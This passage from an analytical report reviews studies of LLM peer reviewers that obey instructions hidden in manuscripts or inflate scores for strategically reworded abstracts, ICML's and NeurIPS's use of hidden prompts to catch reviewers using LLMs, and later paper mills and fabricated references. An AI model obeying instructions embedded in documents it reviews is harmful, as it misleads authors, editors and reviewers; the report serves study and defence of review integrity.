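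After the warning, DeepSeek noticed the hidden text in 61.1% of manuscripts, Gemini in 45.5% and GPT-4 in none. DeepSeek still reversed its verdict in all but one of its 180 tests, two-thirds of which used instructions to accept. Noticing an instruction and resisting it are evidently separate abilities, which matters for anyone relying on an AI reviewer to report tampering. Without a warning, only Claude objected, identifying the hidden text in 19 manuscripts and refusing to review them.

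Choi and colleagues also changed the prompt, but they asked for a strict and critical review instead of warning the model about hidden text. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o mini almost never did, though it recommended only minor revisions for every version of the paper, including those with planted errors. Telling a model to be rigorous therefore seems to do less than telling it what to ignore, although the two experiments used different models and papers.

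*When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) tests AI reviewers on 200 documents, including ICLR 2025 submissions, and introduces a vulnerability score that counts a switch from rejection to acceptance far more heavily than a small rise in rating. This weighting is sensible because an author gains little when an 8 becomes a 9.

### Flattering rewrites with nothing hidden

An author can also raise an AI reviewer's score with visible text. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstract, which makes up about 3.5% of the text of a conference paper, and left the experiments and results alone. They used 40 papers rejected by ICLR 2025, 40 rejected by a 2025 conference for AI-written research, and 20 articles from *Nature Communications*. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash reviewed each version eight times.

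They tried three kinds of rewording. One had to keep the abstract's meaning unchanged, another could vary the content but had to stay faithful to the paper, and the third inflated the paper's claims. They counted a rewording as a success if it raised the average rating and a statistical test found the rise larger than the ordinary variation between reviews. Using the best of the three kinds for each paper, they succeeded with about 38% of the 80 conference papers. Each paper took about five minutes and cost about $1. Among the successes only, ratings rose by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT.

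Some of the successes are probably luck. Their test lets through about one useless rewording in 20, so three attempts per paper could produce false successes for up to about 15% of papers. The observed 38% is well above that, so the effect on conference papers is clearly real. The journal results are much weaker. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried only one kind of rewording on the 20 *Nature Communications* articles, and it worked on four with Gemini and one with GPT. Chance alone would produce about one success in 20, so for GPT there is no good evidence of any effect on journal articles.

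Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the articles' length explains the weaker result, because the abstract makes up only about 1.5% of these longer texts. Another possible reason is that these articles had already passed peer review. Among the conference papers, the rewording worked on more than half of those the AI reviewer had initially clearly rejected, but fewer than 30% of the borderline ones.

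An earlier result from Ye and colleagues helps explain why a few sentences can matter so much. They gave three AI review systems only the title, abstract and introduction of each paper, and the ratings were nearly the same as for the complete papers. One system gave 5.76 for the opening alone and 5.82 for the whole paper. The experiment was done in 2024 with GPT-4o, but a reviewer that forms its view from the opening pages will be sensitive to their wording.

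The pattern of scores also suggests that the AI reviewers were not just rewarding better writing. Ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than ratings for presentation. A clearer abstract might justify a higher score for presentation, but soundness depends on methods and evidence, which had not changed. The new abstracts also scored no higher than the old ones on an automatic measure of fluency, and some scored slightly lower.

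Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) report in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* that larger rewrites have larger effects. They used a collection of more than 500 recent computer science preprints and allowed changes to the framing and discussion throughout a paper, but not to its data, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results. With Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini as reviewers, ratings rose by at least one point out of 10 for 75.1% of papers, and by 1.21 points on average. Most papers were in the rejection range before the rewrite, and some of them crossed the borderline for acceptance.

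The 75.1% and 38% figures are not directly comparable, because the two teams defined success differently and Li, Zhang and colleagues could change far less of each paper. Yang and colleagues also used only preprints with middling scores. They compared their rewrites with simpler revisions and concluded that ordinary polishing does not account for the effect. In some cases the AI reviewer treated a limitation as solved when only the discussion of it had changed.

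Baumann and colleagues tried the simplest version, a single automated rewrite that cost about $0.25 a paper. They rewrote 60 ICLR 2026 submissions using two models and four sets of instructions, then had three AI reviewers (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rate them. The average rating rose by 0.45 points out of 10, with a clear increase in nearly all of the 24 combinations. One of the four sets of instructions told the rewriting model to try to subvert the AI reviewer, so not all of the average increase comes from innocent-looking edits. GPT models had done the rewriting, and the GPT reviewers tended to raise their ratings more than Claude did, which fits earlier evidence that LLMs favour text from their own model family.

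On ICLR's scale, a 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 is just above it, so a gain of half a point to a point could decide a borderline case if editors took the AI's rating at face value. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could shift editors' recommendations, but they report testing only the effect on the AI reviews.

### Where editing ends and manipulation begins

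Authors have always written abstracts with reviewers in mind, and no one objects. ICML judges hidden instructions by the author's intent, but that test cannot work for visible text, because every author wants a favourable review. ICML's comparison of hidden instructions to bribery doesn't fit visible text either, since the human reviewers read the same abstract as the AI.

Baumann and colleagues consider the objection that rewriting a paper with AI simply improves it. They agree that AI can make a manuscript more readable, but they object to a fully automated rewrite that adds no evidence, suits the AI reviewer's preferences and has no human oversight. They also point out that most of the more substantive changes in their rewritten papers were interpretations that the experiments did not support, and that conferences hold authors responsible for everything in a paper. This argument is good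 against careless authors but weaker against an author who reads the AI's version and keeps only what is true, and one of the three kinds of rewording in Li, Zhang and colleagues' study had to preserve the meaning.

Yang and colleagues propose that AI reviewers should not be used to automate review if their ratings systematically rise when only a paper's presentation changes. They allow some credit for clearer writing.

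This seems a better place to put most of the burden. A conference can test its own AI reviewer by this standard, but it cannot find out how an author arrived at a sentence. A rule against AI-assisted rewording would also catch many people who use it for honest reasons, such as authors writing in a second language. Some conferences even encourage authors to revise their papers with advice from AI. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that ICML 2026 had a programme that gave authors AI feedback on their papers before the deadline.

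The condition has a weakness because presentation and content are not fully separable. A clearer account of a method can let a reviewer see that it is sound, and then a higher mark for soundness is correct. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore define manipulation as a change that raises the AI's score but would leave human experts' judgement about the same. This definition works in principle, but applying it strictly would require human experts to rate both versions. Their experiments instead assume that, because the rest of the paper stays the same, the experts' verdict would not change.

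Rewrites are easier to condemn when the text is false. An abstract that claims more than the results support misleads human readers as well as machines, and it was bad practice long before LLMs. Choosing a truthful abstract because an AI reviewer scores it higher misleads nobody about the research, but it does some harm if many people do it. Authors who don't do it, or can't pay for repeated attempts, fall behind, and papers start to sound alike. Baumann and colleagues found that the abstracts and introductions of their rewritten papers were 6.5% more similar to each other than those of the originals. Choosing truthful text this way can fairly be called gaming, but it would be hard to justify punishing it as misconduct.

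### Why the results disagree

Results can differ even between experiments on the same model. Keuper's favourable instruction made GPT-5-mini accept every paper, but a widely reported instruction used by Zhu and colleagues raised the model's average rating by only 0.35 points, from 6.86 to 7.21. The instructions were worded differently, and the experiments differed in other ways too. Keuper added the instruction to text that software had already extracted from the PDF, while Zhu and colleagues put theirs in the PDF itself. Zhu and colleagues also gave the model an example paper for each possible rating and told it to be critical. Keuper reports the share of papers above a threshold, while Zhu and colleagues report an average, and many papers just below a threshold can cross it with little change in the average.

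The studies also differed in the verdicts they used, which alone could explain much of the gap between their baseline acceptance rates. Choi and colleagues' models could recommend revisions, and they never recommended acceptance without the hidden text. Tomazini and colleagues sorted every recommendation into accept or reject, and their models accepted 82% to 98% of manuscripts at baseline. A paper that needed minor revisions probably counted as an acceptance in the second study but not in the first.

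Much of the evidence comes from older and cheaper models. Choi and colleagues tested three models, all of them small. This is realistic in one sense, as Tomazini and colleagues chose free or inexpensive tools because individual reviewers are likely to use them. But results from such models may overstate the vulnerability of better ones. Zhu and colleagues tried two further instructions on GPT-5-mini and the older GPT-4o-mini. Each worked on GPT-5-mini in 30% of cases, while on GPT-4o-mini one worked in 57% and the other in 81%.

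Newer models are not reliably safer, however. In Keuper's tests, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 nano always followed the unfavourable instruction. Li, Xiong and colleagues compared 12 models, including GPT-5.4, and found that hidden instructions still raised a substantial share of low-scoring papers to ratings that would get them accepted, though the effect varied sharply between model families. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether abstracts visibly reworded to get better reviews from the smaller models would also get them from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rewritten abstracts generally worked less often, but when they did work, the gain was about as large.

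All of these experiments simulate a review, and most simulate the laziest kind, in which someone gives a manuscript to a chatbot and accepts the reply. Systems with several stages may behave differently. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests several AI review systems on manuscripts containing manipulative text hidden from human reviewers. Under one of its two scoring methods, the results of two of the existing systems changed only mildly. One of these may have changed little because a second LLM writes the final assessment without receiving the injected instruction. The paper's proposed system had the smallest average change, but the change varied widely between manuscripts, so some reviews may still have been unfair.

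The official AI reviewer at AAAI-26 is closer to these multi-stage designs than to a single chatbot request. None of the experiments described here tested altered papers in a working conference system or measured whether the resulting AI reviews changed human reviewers' minds.

The published experiments also seem to be on older models than the ones reviewers can use in December. The most capable models that these studies name, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were already in use by June 2026. Meanwhile, reviewers have more reason than before to trust AI. In October 2026 King and Worthington reported that AI reviews beat reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They list leniency and vulnerability to manipulation among the worries about AI reviewing, and for manipulation they cite work from 2024 and 2025. Their result is about the quality of reviews when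 nobody has tampered with the paper, so it does not conflict with the experiments on manipulation.

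## What conferences learned by hiding instructions themselves

Conference organisers have hidden instructions in manuscripts to catch reviewers breaking the rules on AI. These tests provide the best evidence on whether LLMs obey hidden text when reviewers use them on real submissions, which laboratory experiments cannot show. ICML 2026 hid instructions in every submission and published the results.

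### Two policies and one check

ICML banned LLMs from reviewing in 2025, and before the next conference the organisers surveyed past reviewers about their preferences. About 40% of respondents strongly preferred to review under a complete ban, and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed LLMs (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). Only 74 people responded, but the organisers concluded that any single rule would alienate a large part of the community.

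ICML therefore ran two policies. Under the ban, reviewers could not use an LLM at any stage, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Under the permissive policy, they could ask an LLM about concepts and related work and have it polish their text, but not ask it for a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, or a draft. For 29.4% of main-track papers, the authors insisted on the ban, and any of them who also reviewed had to be willing to follow it too. ICML assigned 63% of reviewers to the ban, none of whom had strongly preferred the permissive policy. The review form required every reviewer to affirm that they had followed their assigned policy and understood that a breach could lead to desk rejection of their own submissions.

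To check for violations, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026) compiled a list of 170,000 phrases. For each submission, they drew two at random and hid an instruction in the PDF telling an LLM to include both in the review. They then searched the submitted reviews for the phrases. A person read every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

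ICML found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. That is about 1% of all reviews, or 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 written under the ban. ICML deleted these reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with all their reviews, because more than half of each one's reviews contained both phrases.

ICML penalized reciprocal reviewers most heavily. These are the authors whom each submission has to nominate to review other papers. ICML desk-rejected 497 submissions, about 2% of the total, because their nominated reviewer had a match.

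Reports differ on how many reviewers lost papers, because ICML corrected its announcement. The first version attributed the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers. On 26 March 2026 the organisers corrected the number of reviewers to 398, explaining that the other 108 were not the nominated reviewers of any active submission. The papers outnumber the 398 reviewers, presumably because some people were the nominated reviewer for several papers. The penalty was also uneven, since co-authors who may have known nothing about the review lost their submissions, while the 108 lost no papers for the same offence.

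### The chance of a false accusation

ICML based its check on the method of Rao and colleagues, in which the organisers draw the phrase at random, independently of anything a reviewer writes. This avoids a problem with searching for words that LLMs overuse, which would repeatedly accuse the same innocent people if they happen to write that way. If a human-written review contains *k* phrases from a list of *N*, the chance that the organisers drew one of those is *k*/*N*. Adding up these chances for all the reviews gives an upper limit on the probability of accusing even one innocent reviewer. If the limit is too high, the organisers can drop some reviews or phrases from the test, as long as they do so before looking at which phrases they drew.

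ICML's check required two phrases, so the chance of a false match depends on the number of possible pairs. A list of 170,000 phrases contains 170,000 × 169,999 / 2 pairs, or about 14.4 billion. If a human-written review happens to contain 50 of the listed phrases, it contains 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and the chance that one of them is the pair drawn for that paper is about 1 in 12 million. Across 80,000 reviews, close to the conference's total, the expected number of false matches is under 0.01.

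The figure of 50 is an assumption, but the result stays small over a wide range of values. Requiring a single phrase would have been far less safe.

| Listed phrases in each human-written review | Expected false matches in 80,000 reviews, two phrases required | Expected false matches, one phrase required |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0002 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 24 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 94 |

ICML's organisers estimated a 0.0001 probability of even one false match among the reviews written under the ban. The formula gives the same probability for 53,000 reviews if each contains about eight listed phrases.

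No ordinary AI-text detector is nearly this reliable. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classed human-written reviews as LLM-written if an LLM had polished them. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one in 100 human-written reviews would flag around 530 of the 53,000 if people had written them all.

The arithmetic only rules out coincidence. A match is strong evidence that an LLM processed the PDF and produced some of the review's text, but the reviewer may still have formed the judgement unaided. The organisers acknowledged this and said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Under a complete ban, any LLM use was a violation, even if the judgement was the reviewer's own.

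Rao and colleagues had also tested their method on past reviews. They took 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021 and 28,028 from ICLR 2024, none of which contained planted phrases, and added 100 LLM-written reviews with planted phrases to each set. With the probability of any false accusation capped at 1% or lower, the method flagged none of the original reviews. When the planted phrases were invented citations drawn from a list of about 110,000, it caught at least 92 of the 100 LLM-written reviews. With lists of only about 1,000 phrases, it caught at most six. To stay under the cap with a short list, the method had to drop reviews and phrases until hardly any remaining review contained a remaining phrase, which also excluded nearly all the LLM-written reviews. This is probably why ICML's list was so long.

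### Why 1% is a minimum

ICML could catch a reviewer only if the reviewer gave the PDF to an LLM, the LLM obeyed the hidden instruction, and the submitted review still contained both phrases. Agarwal and colleagues expected to catch only some of the most careless cases, in which a reviewer pastes an LLM's output straight into the form. The method was also public for almost the entire review period.

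LLMs failing to follow the hidden instruction explains little of the shortfall. In the organisers' tests shortly before the January 2026 submission deadline, most models followed it over 80% of the time. Allowing for a 20% failure rate would only raise the share of matches under the ban from 1.5% to about 1.9%. The remaining cases must mostly be reviewers who used an LLM without its phrases ending up in their reviews, such as those who asked it to explain the paper and then wrote the review themselves.

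ICML flagged 506 of about 11,000 reviewers under the ban, or under 5%, whereas 22.5% of those who answered the survey admitted using an LLM. Kim and colleagues also ran Pangram's detector on 500 reviews by people whom ICML had randomly assigned to the ban. It classed 48.2% of these as human-written, compared with 35.4% for reviewers randomly assigned to the permissive policy, so the ban evidently changed some people's behaviour. The other 51.8% should not all be counted as violations, because the detector makes errors and may react to text that has been through a grammar checker, which the ban tolerated. The true violation rate is probably closer to the survey figure than to 5% or 50%.

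The organisers had hoped for better compliance. Answers to a question about hypothetical behaviour in their 2025 survey suggested that non-compliance would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", though the organisers advised taking them with "a giant grain of salt". They also expected less evasion than at earlier conferences because most reviewers under the ban had chosen or accepted it.

### What the matches show about manipulation

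ICML's results show that some reviewers give manuscripts to LLMs, that the LLMs obey hidden text in them, and that the reviewers submit the result without noticing anything odd. A hidden request for praise could change a decision through the same steps, because an LLM that obeys hidden text from a conference may also obey hidden text from an author.

Under the permissive policy, about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews contained both phrases, almost twice the rate under the ban. ICML punished nobody for these, and some may have been legitimate, since a reviewer could give the LLM the paper and later ask it to polish the review in the same conversation. Across both groups, an LLM had followed a hidden instruction in nearly 1,800 reviews, or about 2% of the total. If such reviews are distributed at random, a paper with four reviewers has about an 8% chance of getting at least one.

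That figure is only a rough guide to how often a request for praise would have worked. It could be too high, because ICML asked for two harmless phrases, which a busy reviewer can easily overlook. Models may be more suspicious of an instruction to recommend acceptance, though many have obeyed one in laboratory tests. A reviewer who disliked the paper might also notice unearned praise, and would still have to choose the score. The 2% could also be an underestimate, because rewording a review can remove a planted phrase but leave a favourable slant. The reviews date from February and March 2026, and reviewers now have newer models.

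ICML did not test whether such reviews sway editors. The organisers deleted the matched reviews written under the ban and have published no comparison of how papers with and without such reviews fared.

### The dispute at NeurIPS

NeurIPS 2026 adopted a similar check and met more open resistance. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) forbids reviewers to share submissions with any LLM except one that the conference supplies for certain papers, and it forbids authors to use prompt injection. It also warns reviewers with access to the supplied LLM that authors may have adjusted their visible text to get a more favorable response from it. This warning is partly to protect authors who wrote for people.

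Reviewers then began finding hidden instructions in the papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found one in the first of his eight assigned papers. He assumed the authors had put it there and rejected the paper. He withdrew the flag only after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other reviewers discuss it online. He thinks other papers may have been harmed in the same way.

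The strongest objection to the practice seems to be that reviewers may penalise innocent authors for text the conference hid. After the cases of July 2025, a reviewer who finds hidden text has good reason to suspect the author, and the conference's own rules encourage that suspicion. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it was replying to reviewers who noticed the text and asking them not to penalise individual papers. Such replies cannot reach a reviewer who marks a paper down without telling anyone. ICML had a better safeguard, because its standing instructions told reviewers who suspected prompt injection to report it and review the rest of the paper as normal. As in 2025, its rules also spared authors whose hidden text only tried to detect LLM use.

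Auer also objected that "a trap that presumes bad faith" corrodes the relationship on which reviewing depends, and he would prefer a discussion of how to use AI to a ban. This objection has less force at ICML, where reviewers had chosen or accepted the ban and then confirmed in writing that they had kept to it. Authors who asked for a review without LLMs had also trusted their reviewers, and the survey suggests that many reviewers let them down. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review untouched and puts too much blame on reviewers. Workload is one of those problems, and many of the ICML reviewers who admitted questionable uses of LLMs said that they had felt overwhelmed.

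Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, defends the method as "viable and feasible" and says that researchers gave it "overwhelming support". He has a stake in it as a co-inventor and as ICML 2026's scientific integrity chair. Kim and colleagues, who include Shah and ICML's four programme chairs, report more mixed views. Several survey respondents praised the method but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around it. Many wanted conferences to hold reviewers responsible for the reviews they sign and worry less about which tools they used, and some suggested supplying a vetted LLM that keeps a log.

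The NeurIPS version's risk of false accusations is also harder to judge. Atito says she saw the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own. Shah says he shared ICML's methodology with the NeurIPS team, so the prompts may have differed only in their phrases. But if the phrases were the same too, the false-alarm calculation would not apply, because it depends on phrases being drawn at random from a long list for each paper. The committee told The Transmitter that it could not discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective.

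Even a well-designed check of this kind may not last, because it works only while LLMs follow instructions hidden in a document. Authors exploit the same weakness to manipulate AI reviews. If developers fix it, they will protect reviews from this manipulation, but conferences will lose their most reliable way of catching reviewers who paste in an LLM's review.

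## Measuring paper mills and fabricated references

Fake papers can mislead an LLM without any hidden instruction, so the size of the problem depends partly on how many are in the scholarly record. Nobody knows the number, but researchers have tried to estimate it from paper mills' advertisements, the editors who accept suspect papers, the wording of abstracts, and reference lists.

### What a paper mill sells

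A paper mill offers places in a manuscript's author list individually and gets the paper into a journal or conference, sometimes with an editor's help. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven mills, each in a different country. Three advertised on the messaging app Telegram and four on their own websites. The median asking price was $788 for the first author's place on an article and $420 for the fifth. *A scientific paper will cost you around $800* (Richardson, 2026) notes that buying every place on a five-author paper would cost about $3,000 at median prices. The Indian mill asked no more than $200 for a place on an article, while the Russian mill asked up to $5,631. These are asking prices from a convenience sample, and they don't measure how many places the mills sold.

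Paper mills sell to researchers whose careers depend on publications. infoDOCKET's *Authorship for sale* (2025), which excerpts an investigation by *Nature*, attributes the demand to growing numbers of researchers and to rules in many countries that require them to publish in international journals. In a 2022–2023 survey of medical residents in southwest China, 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, having other people write their papers, or writing papers for others. The question covers much more than paper mills, but the result suggests that many of these doctors see authorship as something they can arrange.

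The advertisements reflect what buyers need. About 64% mention Scopus and 27% mention Web of Science, the two large indexes that many universities use to decide which publications count. Four of the seven businesses never name the journal, giving only its index and approximate rank. Mills therefore produce most of their papers to sell authorship, not to deceive AI tools.

Anna Abalkina, who studies paper mills at the Free University of Berlin, calculated that one Russian company made $6.5 million from authorship places it offered between 2019 and 2021. She estimates that the whole industry makes hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which she calls conservative, but other researchers have put the figure at tens of millions.

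### Brokers and editors

A mill also needs somewhere to publish, and brokers sell guaranteed acceptance in a list of journals. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, used archived web pages to reconstruct the list of one such business, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA). The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. An index can drop a journal whose editorial practices look suspect, and its papers then lose their value to many buyers. Scopus later dropped 13 of the 39 Scopus journals on ARDA's 2020 list (33%), compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered that year. ARDA took several dropped journals off its list in 2021 and added new ones. In the five ARDA journals the team examined closely, between 34% and 99% of the articles fell outside the journal's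 subject, such as a paper on roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV/AIDS care.

Some editors also take part. The journal *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each paper, so the team could test whether particular editors had accepted more papers that were later retracted, or that drew comments on PubPeer, than chance would explain. The team also checked whether flagged editors had handled one another's submissions. It identified 45 of the journal's 18,329 editors (0.25%), who had handled 1.3% of all its articles but 30.2% of the retracted ones. *PLOS ONE* has retracted about 6% of the articles these editors accepted, compared with less than 0.2% of those accepted by other editors.

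The method produces some of this concentration, since a high number of retractions was one reason for flagging an editor. *PLOS ONE* also retracts papers in batches, so editors it has investigated will look worse than those it hasn't. The links between the editors are better evidence of collusion. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written articles that *PLOS ONE* retracted. One group, active from 2020 to 2023 and based in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal has retracted more than half of the articles this group accepted, with nearly identical notices.

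According to the price study, a 2024 investigation found that a paper mill had offered one editor $3,000 for every paper accepted. A five-author paper brings in roughly that much at median prices, so a bribe this large would make sense only for more expensive papers.

The most direct evidence of mill activity comes from matching advertisements to published papers. Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, gathered more than 4,000 offers from over 200 social media channels and compared the titles with conference proceedings published by IEEE, a large engineering society. They found 1,720 of the advertised papers in 286 proceedings, including as much as 23.5% of the papers at one conference. This method misses papers that appeared under a different title or that mills never advertised openly, so the real number is probably higher.

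### How fast the output grows

To measure growth, Richardson and colleagues combined lists, compiled by experts, of 32,786 suspected mill papers. The yearly number of these papers doubled about every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific publications doubled every 15 years. At those rates, the yearly number of suspected mill papers grows 16-fold in six years, while the number of all papers grows 1.3-fold.

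The lists contain only papers that people have already found, so some of the growth may reflect better detection, as more people now look for fake papers and have better methods. The 2025 study acknowledges that large-scale fraud may always have existed and only recently come to light. According to its limitations section, experts also agree that most mill papers remain undetected. The doubling time therefore measures growth in suspected papers already identified and is a rough guide to the mills' actual output.

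Retractions have not kept up with paper mills. The number of retracted articles doubled only every 3.3 years, and journals had retracted 34.1% of 2,213 articles that shared duplicated images. In *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, Abalkina and Kleiner estimate that mills have produced 400,000 papers, of which journals have retracted or corrected only 56,000, about one in seven.

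### How many cancer papers resemble mill papers

In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (*BMJ*, 2026), Scancar, Byrne and colleagues tried to estimate the share of cancer papers that come from paper mills. Mills reuse templates, which the team expected to leave traces in titles and abstracts. They trained a classifier on 2,202 cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database lists as retracted mill products, and on an equal number of presumably genuine papers. The classifier flagged 261,245 (9.87%) of 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024.

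The classifier compares wording and does not check the data, so it may flag an honest paper that uses stock phrases or that a mill has copied. Scancar and colleagues call it a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct.

Nor is 9.87% the share of papers that came from mills, because the classifier misses some mill papers and flags some genuine ones. Its sensitivity is the share of mill papers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of genuine papers that it passes. The flagged papers are the mill papers it catches plus the genuine papers it gets wrong:

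flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The team measured both rates on two sets of papers. On papers held back from the training data, the classifier caught 239 of 276 mill papers (86.6%) and passed 263 of 275 genuine ones (95.6%). On a second set, whose suspected mill papers came from lists compiled by image-integrity experts, it caught 2,698 of 3,094 mill papers (87.2%) and passed 3,073 of 3,100 genuine ones (99.1%). The rates from the held-back papers give a true share of (0.0987 + 0.9564 − 1) / (0.8659 + 0.9564 − 1), or 6.7%. The rates from the second set give 10.4%.

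The two results differ almost entirely because of specificity. Lowering sensitivity from 87% to 80% would raise the higher estimate only from 10.4% to 11.4%, but lowering specificity by a few points can remove most of that estimate. The other rows of the table assume a sensitivity of 87%.

| Specificity | Estimated true share of mill papers | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.3% | 100% |
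| 99.1% (experts' set) | 10.4% | 92% |
| 95.6% (held-back papers) | 6.7% | 59% |
| 93% | 3.6% | 32% |
| 90.1% | 0% | 0% |

The 95.6% comes from only 275 genuine papers, so chance alone could put the real figure anywhere from about 92.5% to 97.5%. The true share would then be between 3% and 9%.

Scancar and colleagues assume a true share of 10% and, using the error rates from the held-back papers, conclude that about 30% of the flags would be wrong. But at those error rates, a true share of 10% would have led the classifier to flag 12.6% of the papers, not the observed 9.87%. A true share of 6.7% fits the observed figure and would make about 41% of the flags wrong.

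A more serious problem is that neither set shows how the classifier treats an ordinary honest paper. It is hard to be sure that a paper is genuine, so the team took the comparison papers from sources where they expected little fraud: four prestigious journals, institutions in Sweden, Finland and Norway, and highly cited work from Taiwan. Only 5% of the comparison papers in the training data came from Chinese institutions, all of them from the four journals. Yet the classifier flagged 36% of the cancer papers with a first author in China, and these flagged papers made up about two-thirds of the total.

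The team argue that the classifier is not simply reacting to Chinese authors' English, because 90% of the mill papers it missed had Chinese first authors, compared with 47% of all the validation papers. This is weak evidence, because the 47% includes the genuine papers, few of which seem to have come from China. About nine in ten of the mill papers therefore probably did, so the papers the classifier missed would just have the same mix of countries as the mill papers overall.

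Separating the countries does rule out the lowest estimates. The classifier flagged 3.9% of papers from outside China, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than 3.9% of the genuine ones there. The overall estimate therefore depends mainly on how often it wrongly flags genuine Chinese papers, which nobody has measured. That rate would have to be 36% to explain every flag in China. Even at 20%, the formula would give a mill share of more than 23% among Chinese cancer papers. Mills very probably did produce a substantial share of cancer papers, but there isn't enough evidence to tell whether that share is closer to 5% or 10%.

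The share of flagged papers rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. Even among the top 10% of journals by impact factor, the share passed 10% in 2022. After 2022 the number of flagged papers fell slightly. Publishers may have caught more mill papers, or PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent ones. Mills may also have used AI to move to new templates, which a classifier trained on older retractions would be less likely to recognise.

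### References to papers that do not exist

Invented references are easier to check than wording, because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 LLMs, and all of them made up references, at rates from 14% to 95%. The rate was highest for recent publications, at 99% for papers from 2025 compared with 28% for papers from 2000.

A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University looked for fabricated references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in 2026. The papers dated from January 2023 to February 2026 and came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text articles. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team checked 97.1 million references against the records for their identifiers, then searched four databases for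 the titles of those that did not match. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

CIDRAP gives the rise as four "per 10,000 papers" in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, but this cannot be the share of papers affected. One paper in 277 contained a fabricated reference in early 2026, which is only 36 per 10,000. The 56.9 must count the references themselves, at about 1.6 for each affected paper. Counted by paper, the rise was from one in 2,828 to one in 277, which is still tenfold. (A comparison in the same article, of 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles and 10.6 for other papers, seems to count papers, since the average over the whole audit was 11.2 affected papers per 10,000.)

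The team estimated their system's precision at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references may be real. If these false alarms occurred at a steady rate, they would make up a larger part of the small 2023 figure than of the later ones, and the true rise would be somewhat steeper. The audit probably missed far more fabricated references than it wrongly flagged. As Practical Neurology notes, it did not estimate how many it missed, and it left out references without identifiers. There were about 28 million of these, nearly a quarter of the total.

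Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. This method can count invented references even when they have no identifiers. Some real references never match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the team used the unmatched rate before LLMs as a baseline and counted only the rise above it. By August 2025 this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. They estimated 146,932 invented references across the four collections in 2025, assuming the trend to August continued.

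The two audits disagree widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8,140 invented references entered PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* team found there in just over three years. The *Lancet* count is best read as a minimum, because the team counted only references that carried an identifier and failed several checks. The larger estimate could be too high, because anything besides fabrication that made references harder to match after 2022 would also raise it, such as more citations of new work that the databases had not yet indexed. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound because their matching forgave spelling errors.

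The baseline matters because tools that judge references one at a time make many mistakes. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five such tools on 104 references, 71 of them real. The tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the real ones. Adding up such flags over millions of papers would mostly count the tools' errors.

Both audits found that the steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers needed time to adopt the tools, and journals then took months to publish the papers. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate of invented references also rose with the estimated use of LLMs in writing (a correlation of 0.44). This evidence doesn't prove that LLMs caused any given error, but no other explanation fits both the timing and the affected fields as well.

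### Formulaic papers from public health data

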